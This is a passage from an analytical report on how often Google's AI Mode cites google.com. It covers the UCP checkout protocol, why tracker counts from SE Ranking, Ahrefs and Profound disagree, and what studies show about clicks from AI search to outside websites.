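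The profile is a file on the shop's website that lists the functions its system supports, such as carts, discounts and checkout, and the payment methods it accepts. When an AI system contacts the shop, it points to its own profile, and the shop's system identifies the functions both support. If there are none, the attempt ends.

In Google's demonstration, the AI system orders a $35 bouquet from a flower shop, and the shop's system opens a checkout session and returns the price. A discount code takes off $3.50, which leaves $31.50. The customer pays through a service such as Google Pay. The flower shop is still the seller, so it charges the customer, delivers the bouquet and deals with any complaint.

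The shop chooses where the customer completes the purchase. *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (Rijo, 2026) describes two routes. With native checkout, the customer pays on Google and never visits the shop's site. With cart transfer, Google sends the customer to the shop's site with the cart already filled. A third option, identity linking, lets customers sign in with their store account and keep their loyalty benefits. To offer these options, shops have to build the connection, fill in a form and then wait for Google to select them.

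Cart transfer sends a customer who is ready to buy to the shop's website, which matters if the site depends on visitors. With native checkout, the shop gets the order without the visit, so it loses the chance to show that customer anything else.

UCP reached shoppers gradually. In February 2026 Google said that US customers could buy from Etsy and Wayfair inside AI Mode, with Shopify, Target and Walmart "coming soon", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Launches UCP-Powered Checkout* (2026) reports. According to Rijo's explainer, Target and Walmart started on launch day in January, which is hard to reconcile with Google's statement. In May the checkout spread to ordinary search results, where the search consultant Brodie Clark could find it only on unpaid listings from Wayfair, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands UCP Checkout To Main Search Results*.

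The larger expansion came after Profound's period ended. On 15 October, Google began rolling out Universal Cart in the US. The cart holds products from several shops and uses UCP for both checkout routes. Its launch partners included Nike, Sephora, Target and Walmart. UCP direct checkout came to AI Mode in Canada in November, as Osmundson (2026) reports in *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada*.

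This timing counts against a strong version of Profound's interpretation, which Google hasn't confirmed. The panels are older than UCP: DataForSEO's shoe links date from October 2025, three months before the launch. Most of the panels Profound recorded between April and June probably had no UCP checkout, because few shops offered it. Google says on its help page that the "Buy" button appears only on listings with a particular attribute in the shop's feed, and that the feature is open only to selected merchants.

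Google puts the "Buy" button on product listings in AI Mode, so showing more listings gives it more places to offer a checkout. That would give Google a commercial reason to show more panels, but it isn't evidence that UCP caused the increase. Profound could check its panels for the button to find out how many were connected to UCP.

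## Other counts from June 2025 to November 2026, and why they disagree

Trackers have ranked google.com from first to fifth among the domains AI Mode cites, and put its share at well under 1% to 23.4%. Google changed AI Mode repeatedly during these months, so some of the variation reflects real changes in what it cites. But two counts made within about two months of each other differ by a factor of more than 17, almost certainly because the companies count differently.

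### SE Ranking's two studies

The earliest of these counts is Khromova's, from 20 June 2025. AI Mode's answers for 10,000 US keywords contained 122,617 links, or 12.6 per answer. Google.com came first with 6,971 links (5.7%). The job site Indeed was second with 2,202, followed by Wikipedia, Reddit and YouTube. Business profiles accounted for 97.9% of the google.com links.

SE Ranking ran a larger study on 12 February 2026, covering 68,313 keywords on 20 topics and 1,321,398 citations. Google.com was again first, with 17.42% of citations, more than the next six domains combined. Of the Google.com links, 59% went to results pages and 36.1% to business profiles. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Cites Itself More Often, With More Organic Links* calls the change in link type more useful to know about than the tripled share, because it means the pattern is no longer mostly about local searches.

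Neither study makes this comparison, but their totals show that SE Ranking collected about 0.7 google.com links per keyword in June and 3.4 in February. Links to all other sites rose too, from 11.6 per keyword to 16.0. So at least between these two dates, Google's extra links don't seem to have replaced links to other sites. The keyword lists differed, which could account for part of the change, and the comparison stops two months before Profound's period begins.

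Results-page links accounted for roughly three-quarters of google.com's gain, rising from none to about 2.0 per keyword. Business-card links rose less, from 0.7 to 1.2 per keyword, and business profiles' share of all citations hardly changed, going from 5.6% to 6.3%.

Google.com's share also varied by topic in February. It was 53.18% for travel, 48.74% for entertainment and hobbies, and 30.54% for real estate, but 6.48% for insurance and 5.13% for finance. Google.com still ranked first in all 20 topics except careers and jobs, where AI Mode cited Indeed 3.1 times as often as Google.com.

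### Ahrefs' monthly ranking

Ahrefs replaces its AI Mode ranking every month, so older editions are available mainly as copies made by others. Storyboard18's *AI Mode's top 100 sources revealed* (2025) describes the September 2025 edition, which was based on 5.5 million AI Mode queries and had Wikipedia, YouTube, Google's official blog, Reddit and Google as its top five sites. BloggersPassion's *Top 100 Most Cited Domains in AI Mode* (2026) lists the same five sites in the same order, so it probably reproduces the same data. It lists 1,135,007 mentions for Wikipedia and 568,774 for www.google.com, which is in fifth place.

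The only available source for July 2026 is SEO Day's *Top 50 citation sources in Google AI Mode 2026* (2026), a trade article produced with AI assistance. It lists google.com fourth with a mention share of 7.1%, behind YouTube at 21.1%, Reddit at 18.5% and Facebook at 10.7%. Ahrefs drew the July data from more than three million US search queries. The 7.1% is plausible given the later editions, but a copy of the July edition from Ahrefs would make it more certain.

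Ong reports that google.com rose from third in October to first in November, with a mention share of 23.4%. The monthly changes that Ahrefs lists imply that its share in October was roughly 16% and that the three leading domains were then within about 2.5 percentage points of each other.

Google.com's citations then rose by 53% in one month. Ahrefs can't simply have collected 50% more answers, because the next three domains in the ranking changed by only +14%, −4% and −11%. Google's redesign of AI Mode's links in October might have contributed, but Ahrefs doesn't break google.com's links down by type, so it's hard to say whether they were cards, results pages or something else.

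In the November ranking, Google.com's citations went to 1.54 million distinct pages, compared with about 561,000 for the domain in second place. Either business cards or links to search results could explain the high number, because each business has its own card and each search has its own address.

### An academic count of large companies

Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, used Ahrefs' data to find which sites AI answers cite when they discuss large US companies. Pagadala took the ten largest holdings of each of the eleven S&P 500 sector funds and, on 12 and 13 October 2026, exported the domains cited in answers that named or cited those companies. The ranking left out the companies' own sites.

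Before collecting the data, Pagadala predicted in writing that YouTube would come first in most sectors. For AI Mode the prediction failed. Google.com led in nine of the eleven sectors when the questions came from Ahrefs' set of search queries, and in six of eleven when they came from its set of prompts. (Both totals include communication services, a sector in which Google's parent company is one of the holdings.)

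Pagadala counts the answers that cite a site, so an answer with eight business cards adds as much to the total for www.google.com as an answer with one. Google.com therefore led in these sectors by appearing in a lot of answers. This doesn't independently confirm Ahrefs' ranking, since both use the same index.

### A count made with Profound's software

Tinuiti, a marketing agency that works with Profound, provides the figures that Profound's July report left out. *Who Decides What AI Cites?* (Cornwell, 2026) reports that google.com rose from "well under 1%" of AI Mode citations at the end of 2025 to 4% by July 2026, largely through business profiles and product cards. YouTube had 5% in July, so these figures are consistent with google.com ranking second.

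If google.com's share of citations was about 4% at the end of Profound's period, an 8.4-fold rise means it began at about 0.5%, which agrees with "well under 1%". The best available estimate is therefore that google.com went from about one citation in 200 to about one in 25.

Tinuiti also used the same prompts every quarter, so a change in the questions can't explain the increase in its data, though it might explain Profound's result. Tinuiti's increase could still come from a change in what the software records.

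The 4% may be too low for Profound's full dataset. Tinuiti tracked nine commercial categories, including clothing, electronics and non-prescription medicines, but not hotels, restaurants or real estate, where Profound says the change was concentrated.

### The counts side by side

| Count | Date | Questions | Divided by | Google.com's share | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khromova (SE Ranking) | 20 June 2025 | 10,000 US keywords | All links | 5.7% | 1st |
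| Ahrefs, via Storyboard18 and BloggersPassion | September 2025 | 5.5 million queries | Nothing, as these are totals | 568,774 mentions | 5th |
| Cornwell (Profound's software) | End of 2025 | Fixed prompts in nine commercial categories | All citations | Well under 1% | Not given |
| SE Ranking | 12 February 2026 | 68,313 keywords on 20 topics | All citations | 17.42% | 1st |
| Profound | 15 April to 30 June 2026 | Not given | All citations | Not given, but up 8.4-fold | 2nd |
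| Cornwell (Profound's software) | July 2026 | Same prompts as at the end of 2025 | All citations | 4% | Not given |
| Ahrefs, via SEO Day | July 2026 | Over three million US queries | Citations of the top 50 domains | 7.1% | 4th |
| Pagadala (Ahrefs' index) | 12–13 October 2026 | Answers about large US companies | Nothing, as this ranks domains by number of answers | Not given | 1st in 9 of 11 sectors (search queries) or 6 of 11 (prompts) |
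| Ong (Ahrefs) | October 2026 | Broad US queries | Citations of the top 50 domains | About 16%, estimated from November | 3rd |
| Ong (Ahrefs) | November 2026 | Broad US queries | Citations of the top 50 domains | 23.4% | 1st |

Search Engine Journal treated the results from Profound and SE Ranking as evidence of the same pattern, based on similar measures but different data and dates. Both results show that AI Mode often cites Google, but they differ on how often. The table shows that the dates can't fully explain the difference, because SE Ranking's share in February was already more than four times the share that Cornwell reports for July, after the rise.

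### Ahrefs divides by fewer citations

Ahrefs divides by the citations of the top 50 domains only, so its percentages are always higher than shares of all citations would be. Ahrefs doesn't say how much higher.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the 50 most cited sites in AI Overviews received 48.3% of all citations. If the same were true of AI Mode, Ahrefs' 7.1% for July would be about 3.4% of all citations, and its 23.4% for November would be about 11%. These are rough estimates, and the true figures are probably lower, because AI Mode seems to spread its links more widely, judging by data from June 2025. That month, google.com and the next ten domains together had less than 18% of AI Mode's links, whereas the top ten sites alone had 29.7% of citations in AI Overviews.

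After this adjustment, Ahrefs and Cornwell roughly agree about July. SE Ranking's February share remains far higher than either.

Comparing google.com with YouTube within each dataset avoids the problem because the denominator cancels out. SE Ranking's February data had roughly six or seven google.com links for every YouTube link, while Ahrefs' July data had about one google.com link for every three YouTube links. The second ratio is around twenty times lower, even though Profound found google.com rising strongly between those dates, so most of the disagreement between SE Ranking and Ahrefs must have a cause other than change over time.

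### What counts as Google

Adding YouTube, which trackers count separately, raises SE Ranking's February figure from 17.42% to around 20%. The effect is much larger in Ahrefs' July ranking, where google.com and YouTube together had 28.2% and would have ranked first by a clear margin.

The BloggersPassion list counts Google's blog (601,835 mentions) and support pages (79,057) separately from www.google.com. Together, the three had about 1.25 million mentions, more than Wikipedia. A headline based on this list could therefore put Google fifth or first, depending on whether its sites are combined.

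SE Ranking includes links to Google Support in google.com's total, whereas they have their own row in the list above. But support pages made up only 1.7% of SE Ranking's google.com links, so including them has very little effect on its figure for google.com's share.

### Different questions

SE Ranking's results by topic show how much the choice of questions could matter. Suppose a tracker uses only questions about travel and finance, and every answer has the same number of links. Google.com's share would be about 10% if 10% of the questions were about travel, and about 29% if half were. It would be 17.42% if about a quarter were.

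The trackers use different question sets. According to Pagadala, Ahrefs takes its queries from its own keyword database and from "People also ask", the box of related questions in Google's ordinary results, and runs about 24 million queries a month on AI Mode. Questions from that box tend to ask for an explanation, such as how long rice keeps in the fridge, so there's usually no business or product to put on a card. This might be why google.com ranked lower in Ahrefs' July data than in SE Ranking's. But Ahrefs doesn't publish the proportion of local questions, so outsiders can't check.

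The most-cited site can differ even between two sets from the same company. In Pagadala's data, google.com did not lead in health care for either set, but in the energy, utilities and materials sectors it led for search queries while another site led for prompts. The dates, country and companies were the same for both sets.

### Many cards in one answer

Google.com's lead in the June 2025 study depended on long lists of businesses in fewer than one answer in ten. The study's 6,824 business profile links came from 902 answers, about 7.6 each. If each of those answers had contained only one such link, google.com would have had about 1,050 links in total, or 0.9% of the links that remained. It would have fallen from first place to below the personal finance site NerdWallet, which had 1,523.

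It also means that a small increase in the number of local questions would raise google.com's share far more than a newspaper's.

These lists can't be the whole explanation, because google.com also did well when Pagadala counted answers. By October 2026, it seems to have had links in many answers and several links in some of them. But Pagadala looked only at answers about large companies, many of which, such as Walmart and Amazon, sell products or have shops that a card could show.

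### Links in the text and links beside it

The largest difference between trackers may be where in the answer they look for links. Khromova sorted the June 2025 links by position. About 91% were in a separate block to the right of the text, and 8.9% were in the text. Of the 6,971 links to Google.com, 6,833 were in the text.

| Links counted | All links | Links to google.com | Google.com's share |
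|---|---|---|---|
| In the text only | 10,915 | 6,833 | 62.6% |
| Everywhere else | 111,702 | 138 | 0.1% |
| All of them | 122,617 | 6,971 | 5.7% |

Three companies could have collected the same answers on the same day and correctly reported that google.com had 63%, 6% or almost none of the citations. The low figure describes the pages AI Mode lists as sources, and the high one what people can click on as they read.

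Profound's software may have recorded mostly the listed sources at the end of 2025, which would explain why google.com had well under 1% in its data while SE Ranking was finding much more. This is a guess, because neither Profound nor Cornwell says which positions the software covers. It is a fairly good guess, though, because the effect would be large enough to explain the gap without any unusual behaviour from Google.

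### Why 17.42% can't be where Profound's rise began

SE Ranking's February figure of 17.42% and Profound's 8.4-fold rise can't belong to the same series, because a rise that large from 17.42% would put google.com's share of citations above 100%.

These counts could be reconciled if google.com's share fell between 12 February and 15 April. Google might, for example, have removed the links to results pages, which made up 59% of SE Ranking's google.com links. But removing all of them would still have left google.com with about 8% of the remaining citations, and 8.4 times that is 67%, which is too high for a domain in second place. Google would have had to remove most of the business cards as well.

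Cornwell's data make a fall even less likely. Profound's software put google.com's share well under 1% at the end of 2025, about six weeks before SE Ranking found 17.42%. If both had measured the same thing correctly, the share would have had to jump in January, collapse by April and then rise again. Neither company's account shows any sign of this.

Differences in the questions asked probably explain some of the gap, since Tinuiti had no travel or entertainment category, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Even in finance, one of the topics where SE Ranking found google.com's share lowest, that share was 5.13%, several times what Cornwell reports across nine categories with many shops and products.

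Profound's software might also count each domain only once per answer, which could produce a gap of about the size observed. In the June 2025 data, counting this way would reduce the 6,824 business profile links to 902, while the counts for most other domains would fall by less.

The most likely explanation is that Profound and SE Ranking recorded different links or counted repeated links differently, and that their choice of questions widened the gap. The rise Profound reported could still be real, because a consistent method can detect a change even when it misses many links.

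The method may also have been inconsistent. In the first-quarter *AI Citation Trends Report* (2026), Cornwell describes a 46% fall in the AI Overviews citations that Profound's software tracked between November 2025 and January 2026, and thinks at least part of it reflects changes in the software's ability to trigger and record AI Overviews rather than in how many links people saw. AI Mode citations stayed about the same over those months, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody has published the equivalent numbers for April to June.

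### The same question can bring up different links

AI Mode's links change a lot when the same search is repeated. Khromova ran the full keyword list three times on 20 June 2025. For the 9,451 keywords that got an answer every time, an average of 9.2% of the web addresses appeared in all three runs. About a fifth of these keywords had no address in common across the runs, and six had identical links each time.

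Yet google.com ranked first in every run, with a share between 5.5% and 5.7%. Indeed's share stayed between 1.7% and 1.8%. These shares are stable because they are calculated from thousands of answers, so a link that disappears from one answer is usually balanced by a new link to the same site in another. Google.com's share may also be stable because the cards for recommended businesses are on google.com, whichever businesses AI Mode picks. If it recommends six plumbers in one run and six different plumbers in the next, all twelve cards are on google.com.

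A business owner who searches once and doesn't find their card has therefore learned very little, but this randomness hardly matters for a tracker with a large sample. By a rough calculation, a new random sample of 10,000 similar keywords would usually change google.com's share by less than half a percentage point, so chance can't explain the difference between 5.7% and 17.42%, or between 17.42% and 4%.

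Small differences in how trackers search are more of a concern, because they can push every answer in the same direction. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such differences on AI Overviews in December 2025, scoring the overlap in sources between two runs from 0 (none shared) to 1 (identical). Runs from the same type of device and the same city averaged 0.66, compared with 0.78 for ordinary search results. The AI Overviews score fell to 0.55 when one run used a phone and the other a computer. Changing the city had little effect.

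Wording also affected which sources appeared. Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to 200 questions, such as adding a question mark or changing "what is" to "what's". The sources changed much more after these edits than between two runs of the same question. A tracker that uses keywords could therefore get different links from one that uses full questions, even if both cover the same subjects.

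Trackers might also record different results from the ones people see. Grossman and colleagues compared automated searches with searches made by hand in a signed-in browser. The AI Overviews sources from the two methods were about as similar as those from two automated searches. Khromova also got similar AI Mode results with and without a Google login.

Those tests are now somewhat old. Pagadala cites two PPC Land reports from October 2026 about Google serving altered results to trackers. In one, the tracking company Nozzle found swapped results on 8% of pages. In the other, Ahrefs said that 5% to 20% of the results Google serves to such tools are altered. If this also affects AI Mode, some of the change in Ahrefs' ranking between October and November could be an artefact. It is unclear whether it does, since both figures appear to be about search results in general.

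### The 2025 finding on AI Overviews

SE Ranking had found Google linking to itself before AI Mode was widely available. In May 2025, Search Engine Journal's *Google Links To Itself* reported on SE Ranking's study of AI Overviews, which covered 100,013 keywords in four US states and Washington, D.C. Of the 141,507 AI Overviews it collected, 61,437 (43.42%) linked to Google's own search results. These typically had four to six such links.

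The 43% is a share of AI Overviews answers, while AI Mode's 17.42% is a share of citations, so quoting them together, as people still do, makes it look as if Google's links to itself have become less common. AI Overviews had 13.3 sources on average. If that average includes the Google links, they made up roughly 13% to 20% of all links. On that basis, AI Overviews in 2025 and AI Mode in early 2026 look rather similar.

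These links opened another Google search, unlike the cards in Profound's report. They were much like the results-page links that SE Ranking found in AI Mode the following February. AI Mode had no such links in June 2025, so the practice seems to have begun in AI Overviews and spread to AI Mode.

More recent studies of AI Overviews found google.com cited much less often. It isn't among the five most cited sites in Xu and colleagues' data, where YouTube leads with 5.49% and *USA Today* is fifth with 2.80%. Cornwell puts google.com at 0.4% in July 2026. Google may have removed many of the links to its own results, or these studies may have counted the listed sources and left out links in the text. But Grossman and colleagues found that google.com and YouTube appeared for more questions in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, so google.com hadn't disappeared by December 2025.

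The cards may now be spreading from AI Mode to AI Overviews. Tinuiti's *AI Citation Trends Report* for the fourth quarter of 2026 says the share of AI Overviews citations going to business profiles and product cards quadrupled from the third quarter. If the third-quarter share was close to Cornwell's 0.4%, the fourth-quarter share would still be less than 2%.

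## What is known about visits to other websites

No published study has measured whether google.com citations in AI Mode reduce visits to other websites. A Google card for a restaurant, for example, reduces visits to the restaurant's website only if some people would otherwise have gone there.

In the restaurant example, AI Mode shows a card, which the user opens or ignores. From an open card, they might go to the restaurant's website, phone to book a table, look at another card or stop there. Trackers have measured the first step, when AI Mode shows the card. Google could measure the later steps from its own records but hasn't published any figures. Researchers have measured how often people leave AI Mode for other websites, but they give one rate that combines answers with and without cards.

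Click figures for the cards would also need a baseline. Suppose 100 people see an answer that names a restaurant in plain text, and five of them find its website. Google then attaches a card to the name, 20 people open it, and eight continue to the website. The card has added three visits. But if the name used to link straight to the website and 15 people clicked it, the card has reduced visits by seven.

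The closest evidence comes from studies of boxes that Google added to its ordinary results long before AI Mode. *Market or Markets?* (2024), a paper on competition in search, reviews several of these studies. In one, Edelman and Lai (2016) used small differences in people's queries that determined whether Google showed its flight box. The box cut unpaid clicks to travel agencies such as Expedia by 55% and raised paid clicks by 65%, so the agencies may have paid for some visits they used to get for free. Another study in the review found that Google's local and shopping boxes lowered the click rate for other companies' sites, and that the local boxes raised it for Google's own services.

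Cards in AI Mode could easily have a similar effect on visits to other websites. But the older boxes appeared alongside a list of links that people were used to clicking, and AI Mode has no such list. If few people leave an AI Mode answer for another website anyway, there are fewer visits for the cards to divert.

### How often people leave AI Mode

The first large dataset suggests that very few AI Mode searches in 2025 led to visits to other websites. Similarweb gave the marketing agency iPullRank daily figures on more than 100,000 AI Mode users from the US launch on 20 May to 19 August. *Signals in the Clickstream* (Sussman, 2025) reports that less than about 3% of their searches led to a click to a non-Google site. YouTube, which Google owns, was one of the most common destinations, so "non-Google" seems to mean outside google.com.

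People who left AI Mode for another site looked at three or four pages there and stayed two and a half to four minutes. After an ordinary Google search, people looked at about six pages and stayed about five minutes. Sussman suggests that AI Mode users were quickly checking a claim in the answer, or that many links were broken or off-topic.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that between October 2024 and July 2025, 31.1% of Google queries on US desktop computers led to a visit to an outside site. That is more than ten times the AI Mode rate, but the two groups of searches were very different. AI Mode was hard to find in its first months, so its users had gone looking for it, and some were probably trying it out. Someone who wanted to reach their bank's website, for example, had little reason to use it.

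Business cards can't explain most of the low click-through rate. In a June 2025 count, midway through this period, SE Ranking found links to business profiles in only about 9% of AI Mode answers. If the answers in Similarweb's panel were similar, people rarely clicked through to outside sites even when an answer had no business card.

The 3% figure is also old, and Google's later changes to the links could have moved the rate in either direction.

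### Experiments with AI Overviews and AI Mode

The 38% drop in clicks often quoted in discussions of AI Mode was measured for AI Overviews. It comes from a randomised experiment that Agarwal and Sen (2026) describe in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the US. Each person installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. For 396 people, the extension left Google as it was. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

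About 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who had it hidden, which gives the 38% drop. These searches led to no outside click 72% of the time with the overview and 54% without it. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. In a June 2026 revision of the paper, the drop is 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

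The drop across all searches was smaller, about 19%, because most searches had no overview. Hiding an overview at the top of the page raised outside clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, but hiding one further down made no difference.

An earlier observational study found a similar pattern. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked on a search result in 8% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the overview about 1% of the time. Questions that bring up an overview might attract fewer clicks anyway, so this study alone couldn't show that the overviews caused the difference.

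Most of the 38% drop in visits in Agarwal and Sen's experiment seems to have come from people who read the summary and didn't click on anything. Overviews didn't noticeably change how often people clicked on other parts of Google, although the experiment measured this less precisely. The concern about Google cards is that people click on a Google page when they might have clicked on someone else's, so the 38% shouldn't be treated as a measure of visits lost to the cards.

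Agarwal and Sen also sent the searches of a third group, of 295 people, to AI Mode. This table compares all three groups across all their searches:

| | Google as usual | AI Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Searches with no outside click | 60% | 50% | 70% |

People in the AI Mode group clicked on outside sites about 31% less than people who used Google as usual. Agarwal and Sen call this result exploratory because many people in the group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed may not have been typical. They also counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, so the number of clicks per question would be even lower.

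Even so, 30% of searches in the AI Mode group led to an outside click, about ten times the rate in the iPullRank data. This is probably because the experiment sent people to AI Mode for every search, including those where they just wanted to reach a particular site. The early users in 2025 had chosen AI Mode, presumably for questions they wanted it to answer. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people click through from AI Mode today.

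A second experiment, from March 2026, is stronger evidence on AI Mode. Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues observed about 1,100 US Chrome users for three days, then randomly assigned each person to ordinary Google, Google with AI Overviews hidden, or AI Mode for the following week. The AI Mode group's click-through rate to outside sites fell by 18.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.3 to 22.2), according to Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both*. The share of people who clicked through to a news site fell by 12.5 points, to Reddit by 21.2 points, and to Wikipedia by 9.9 points. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that people in the AI Mode group were more likely to drop out.

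The experiment forced people to use AI Mode. Participants had used it for 0.6% of their searches before the experiment, and the AI Mode group used it for 94.7% during it. Of the 309 people in that group who answered an open question at the end, 47 said they had trouble getting to specific websites. One typed in a site's name and found that AI Mode "would tell me about the website instead". Someone with a choice would probably use ordinary search to reach a specific site, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect on a typical user. The participants were also younger and more educated than the US population, and the experiment lasted a week, which is too short to show how habits change.

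Both experiments took place before 15 April, when Profound's measurements began. They make it fairly clear that AI Mode was already sending fewer people to outside sites than ordinary search was, but they can't show whether the later increase in cards reduced those visits further.

Evidence from Reddit is another reason not to apply findings on AI Overviews to AI Mode. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares Reddit communities that Google's AI features can draw on with adult communities that they exclude. Under AI Overviews, communities about experience goods, which people have to try before they can judge, saw an extra benefit. The paper interprets this as a discovery effect, meaning that the overviews helped people find discussions they wanted to read. Most of the extra benefit disappeared after AI Mode's global rollout in August 2025.

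### Searches that end without a click

The best-known figure on lost visits covers nearly all of Google Search. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) used Similarweb's panel to estimate that 68.01% of US Google searches ended without a click between January and April 2026. SparkToro, which sells audience research software, includes visits to Google Maps and YouTube in its count of clicks. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* and others describe the 68% as searches without a visit to another website, but the share of such searches must be higher because some of the clicks went to Google's own sites.

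SparkToro's data allow a rough estimate of how many searches end without a click to an outside site. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows*, 1,000 searches led to 232 clicks on unpaid links to the open web. These were 66% of all clicks, while 27% went to Google's own properties and 6% to ads. If every ad click led to an outside site, 1,000 searches produced about 253 outside clicks. So at least roughly 75% of searches ended without one, and more if some searches produced several.

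In 29% of all searches, the user's next step was another Google search, which may have led to a click, so the 75% figure is not the share of people who failed to find a website.

The study provides little evidence about AI Mode, which accounted for only 0.34% of the searches. Similarweb's figure for October was 6.8%, so a repeat of the study could have quite different results. The study also leaves out searches in Google's mobile app, where SparkToro expects even fewer clicks.

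The trend is less certain than the level because SparkToro's figure for 2024, 60.45%, came from a different company's panel. SparkToro calls its chart of the different years "a bit of apples and oranges".

### What Search Console counts

Google has included AI Mode in Search Console since June 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* reproduces the counting rules. A click on a link to an external page counts as a click, and an impression means Google showed the user a link to the site. A follow-up question counts as a new query, so a site can get several impressions from one conversation.

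Opening a restaurant's card doesn't count as a click under this definition, because the card is on google.com. Someone could read the card, phone the restaurant and book a table without adding a click to the restaurant's Search Console report. If they follow the website link on the card, they reach an external page, but Google's definition doesn't specify whether this counts as a click from AI Mode. If they go through the "More about" button instead, the last click comes from an ordinary results page, so Search Console would presumably attribute it to ordinary search.

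For the first year, Google included AI Mode's clicks and impressions in each site's overall totals, with no way to filter them. If a site's clicks fell, its owner couldn't tell whether AI Mode had contributed.

On 3 June 2026, Google began giving some site owners separate reports for its AI features. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes reports of impressions, which owners could break down by page, country, device and date. The reports did not include clicks and combined AI Overviews with AI Mode.

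These impressions differ from a tracker's citations. If one AI answer links to two pages of a newspaper, the newspaper's chart shows one impression, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*. A tracker that counts every link would record two citations.

Google announced the click data on 1 December 2026. Site owners worldwide can now see clicks and click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions). *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that they can also see groups of similar queries, but not individual queries, which Google says it withholds for privacy reasons. AI Overviews and AI Mode still share one report.

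A newspaper can see in the new data how many visits it got from Google's AI features, but not how many it lost to them. Wilson-Beales (2026), a publishing consultant, makes this point in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*. If a reader asks AI Mode a question and gets the answer without seeing a link to the newspaper, the report records no impression or click, even if the reader would have found the newspaper through ordinary search.

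A site can estimate how many clicks Google's AI features send it by leaving them for a while. Google began testing an opt-out in June, and one site used it to estimate that AI Overviews and AI Mode had been sending it 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). Its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks during the opt-out, in which case it would lose less than 21% overall. Google can still answer from other sources when a site opts out, so this test can't show what would happen without the AI answer.

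### Google's claims about more searches and better clicks

Google has argued since 2025 that its AI features are good for websites. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote that total unpaid clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. Reid also reported slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the user doesn't quickly go back to Google. Reid argued that people search more because of AI, see more links, and click when they want more detail. Reid attributed reports of dramatic declines to flawed methods, but published no click counts.

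Reid's claim about volume could be true even though people now click less often per search. SparkToro's figures for clicks on unpaid links fell from 360 per 1,000 searches in 2024 to 232 in 2026. If both figures are right, Google would have needed about 55% more searches to send the same number of clicks. Only Google knows whether that happened. Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that Google had criticised other people's choice of dates but had itself compared clicks with only one earlier year, and asked how they compared with two or three years before.

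Google's claim about quality is easier to test. If AI Overviews mainly removed visits by people who would have left at once, the remaining visits should be longer. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between people who saw overviews and people who had them hidden, either in how quickly they left websites or in how long they stayed. This contradicts Google's explanation, at least for desktop users in early 2026. The only comparable evidence for AI Mode is from iPullRank, which found that visits from AI Mode were shorter than those from ordinary search. Shorter visits aren't necessarily worse, since some people might have gone straight to what they needed.

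Google's claim that people search more is hard to check because Google hasn't said what counts as a search. Wang and colleagues found that people in the AI Mode group had about 0.9 fewer search sessions a day, from an average of 4.0. Search Console treats every follow-up question as a new query. If Google counts searches the same way, someone could use Google less often and still raise the total number of searches by asking more questions each time. For AI Overviews, Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches over two weeks.

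In July 2026, Nick Fox, a Google senior vice president, wrote that Google's AI features alone were sending billions of clicks to websites every week. Southern (2026) notes in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* that outsiders can't check this. "Billions" could mean two billion or twenty billion, and two billion would be less than one click a week for each of the 2.5 billion people who see AI Overviews in a month.

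Google repeated the claim when it released the click data in December, and added that 50% of sites with daily impressions in its AI features had a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. The other half had a rate that was the same or lower. Each site also counts equally in this figure, whether it is a small blog or a national newspaper, so most of the traffic could be on sites that had a lower rate in the AI features.

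A site could count towards Google's 50% and still be losing visitors. Suppose a recipe site appears in ordinary results 1,000 times a month and gets 50 clicks. Google then starts answering half of those searches with AI. The site appears in 100 of the AI answers and gets 7 clicks from them, and it gets 25 clicks from its remaining 500 appearances in ordinary results. Its click-through rate is 7% in the AI features and about 5% overall, so it counts towards the 50% even though its monthly visits have fallen from 50 to 32.

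Site owners' first results are mixed. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports that in a check of ten sites, the combined click-through rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate for web search. Wilson-Beales found that AI features usually had a lower rate than Search overall on the publishers' sites he checked, and that on most of them the rate had fallen while impressions rose. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) describes others who reported equal or better rates. The sites were not a random sample, and the reports don't give separate figures for AI Mode, so they can't confirm or refute Google's figure.

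### Local businesses and publishers

A newspaper earns money from visits to its website, through ads and subscriptions, so it loses revenue when a reader gets everything they need from AI Mode. A restaurant can gain customers without a website visit, for example when someone sees on its card that it takes large groups, then phones to book a table for ten.

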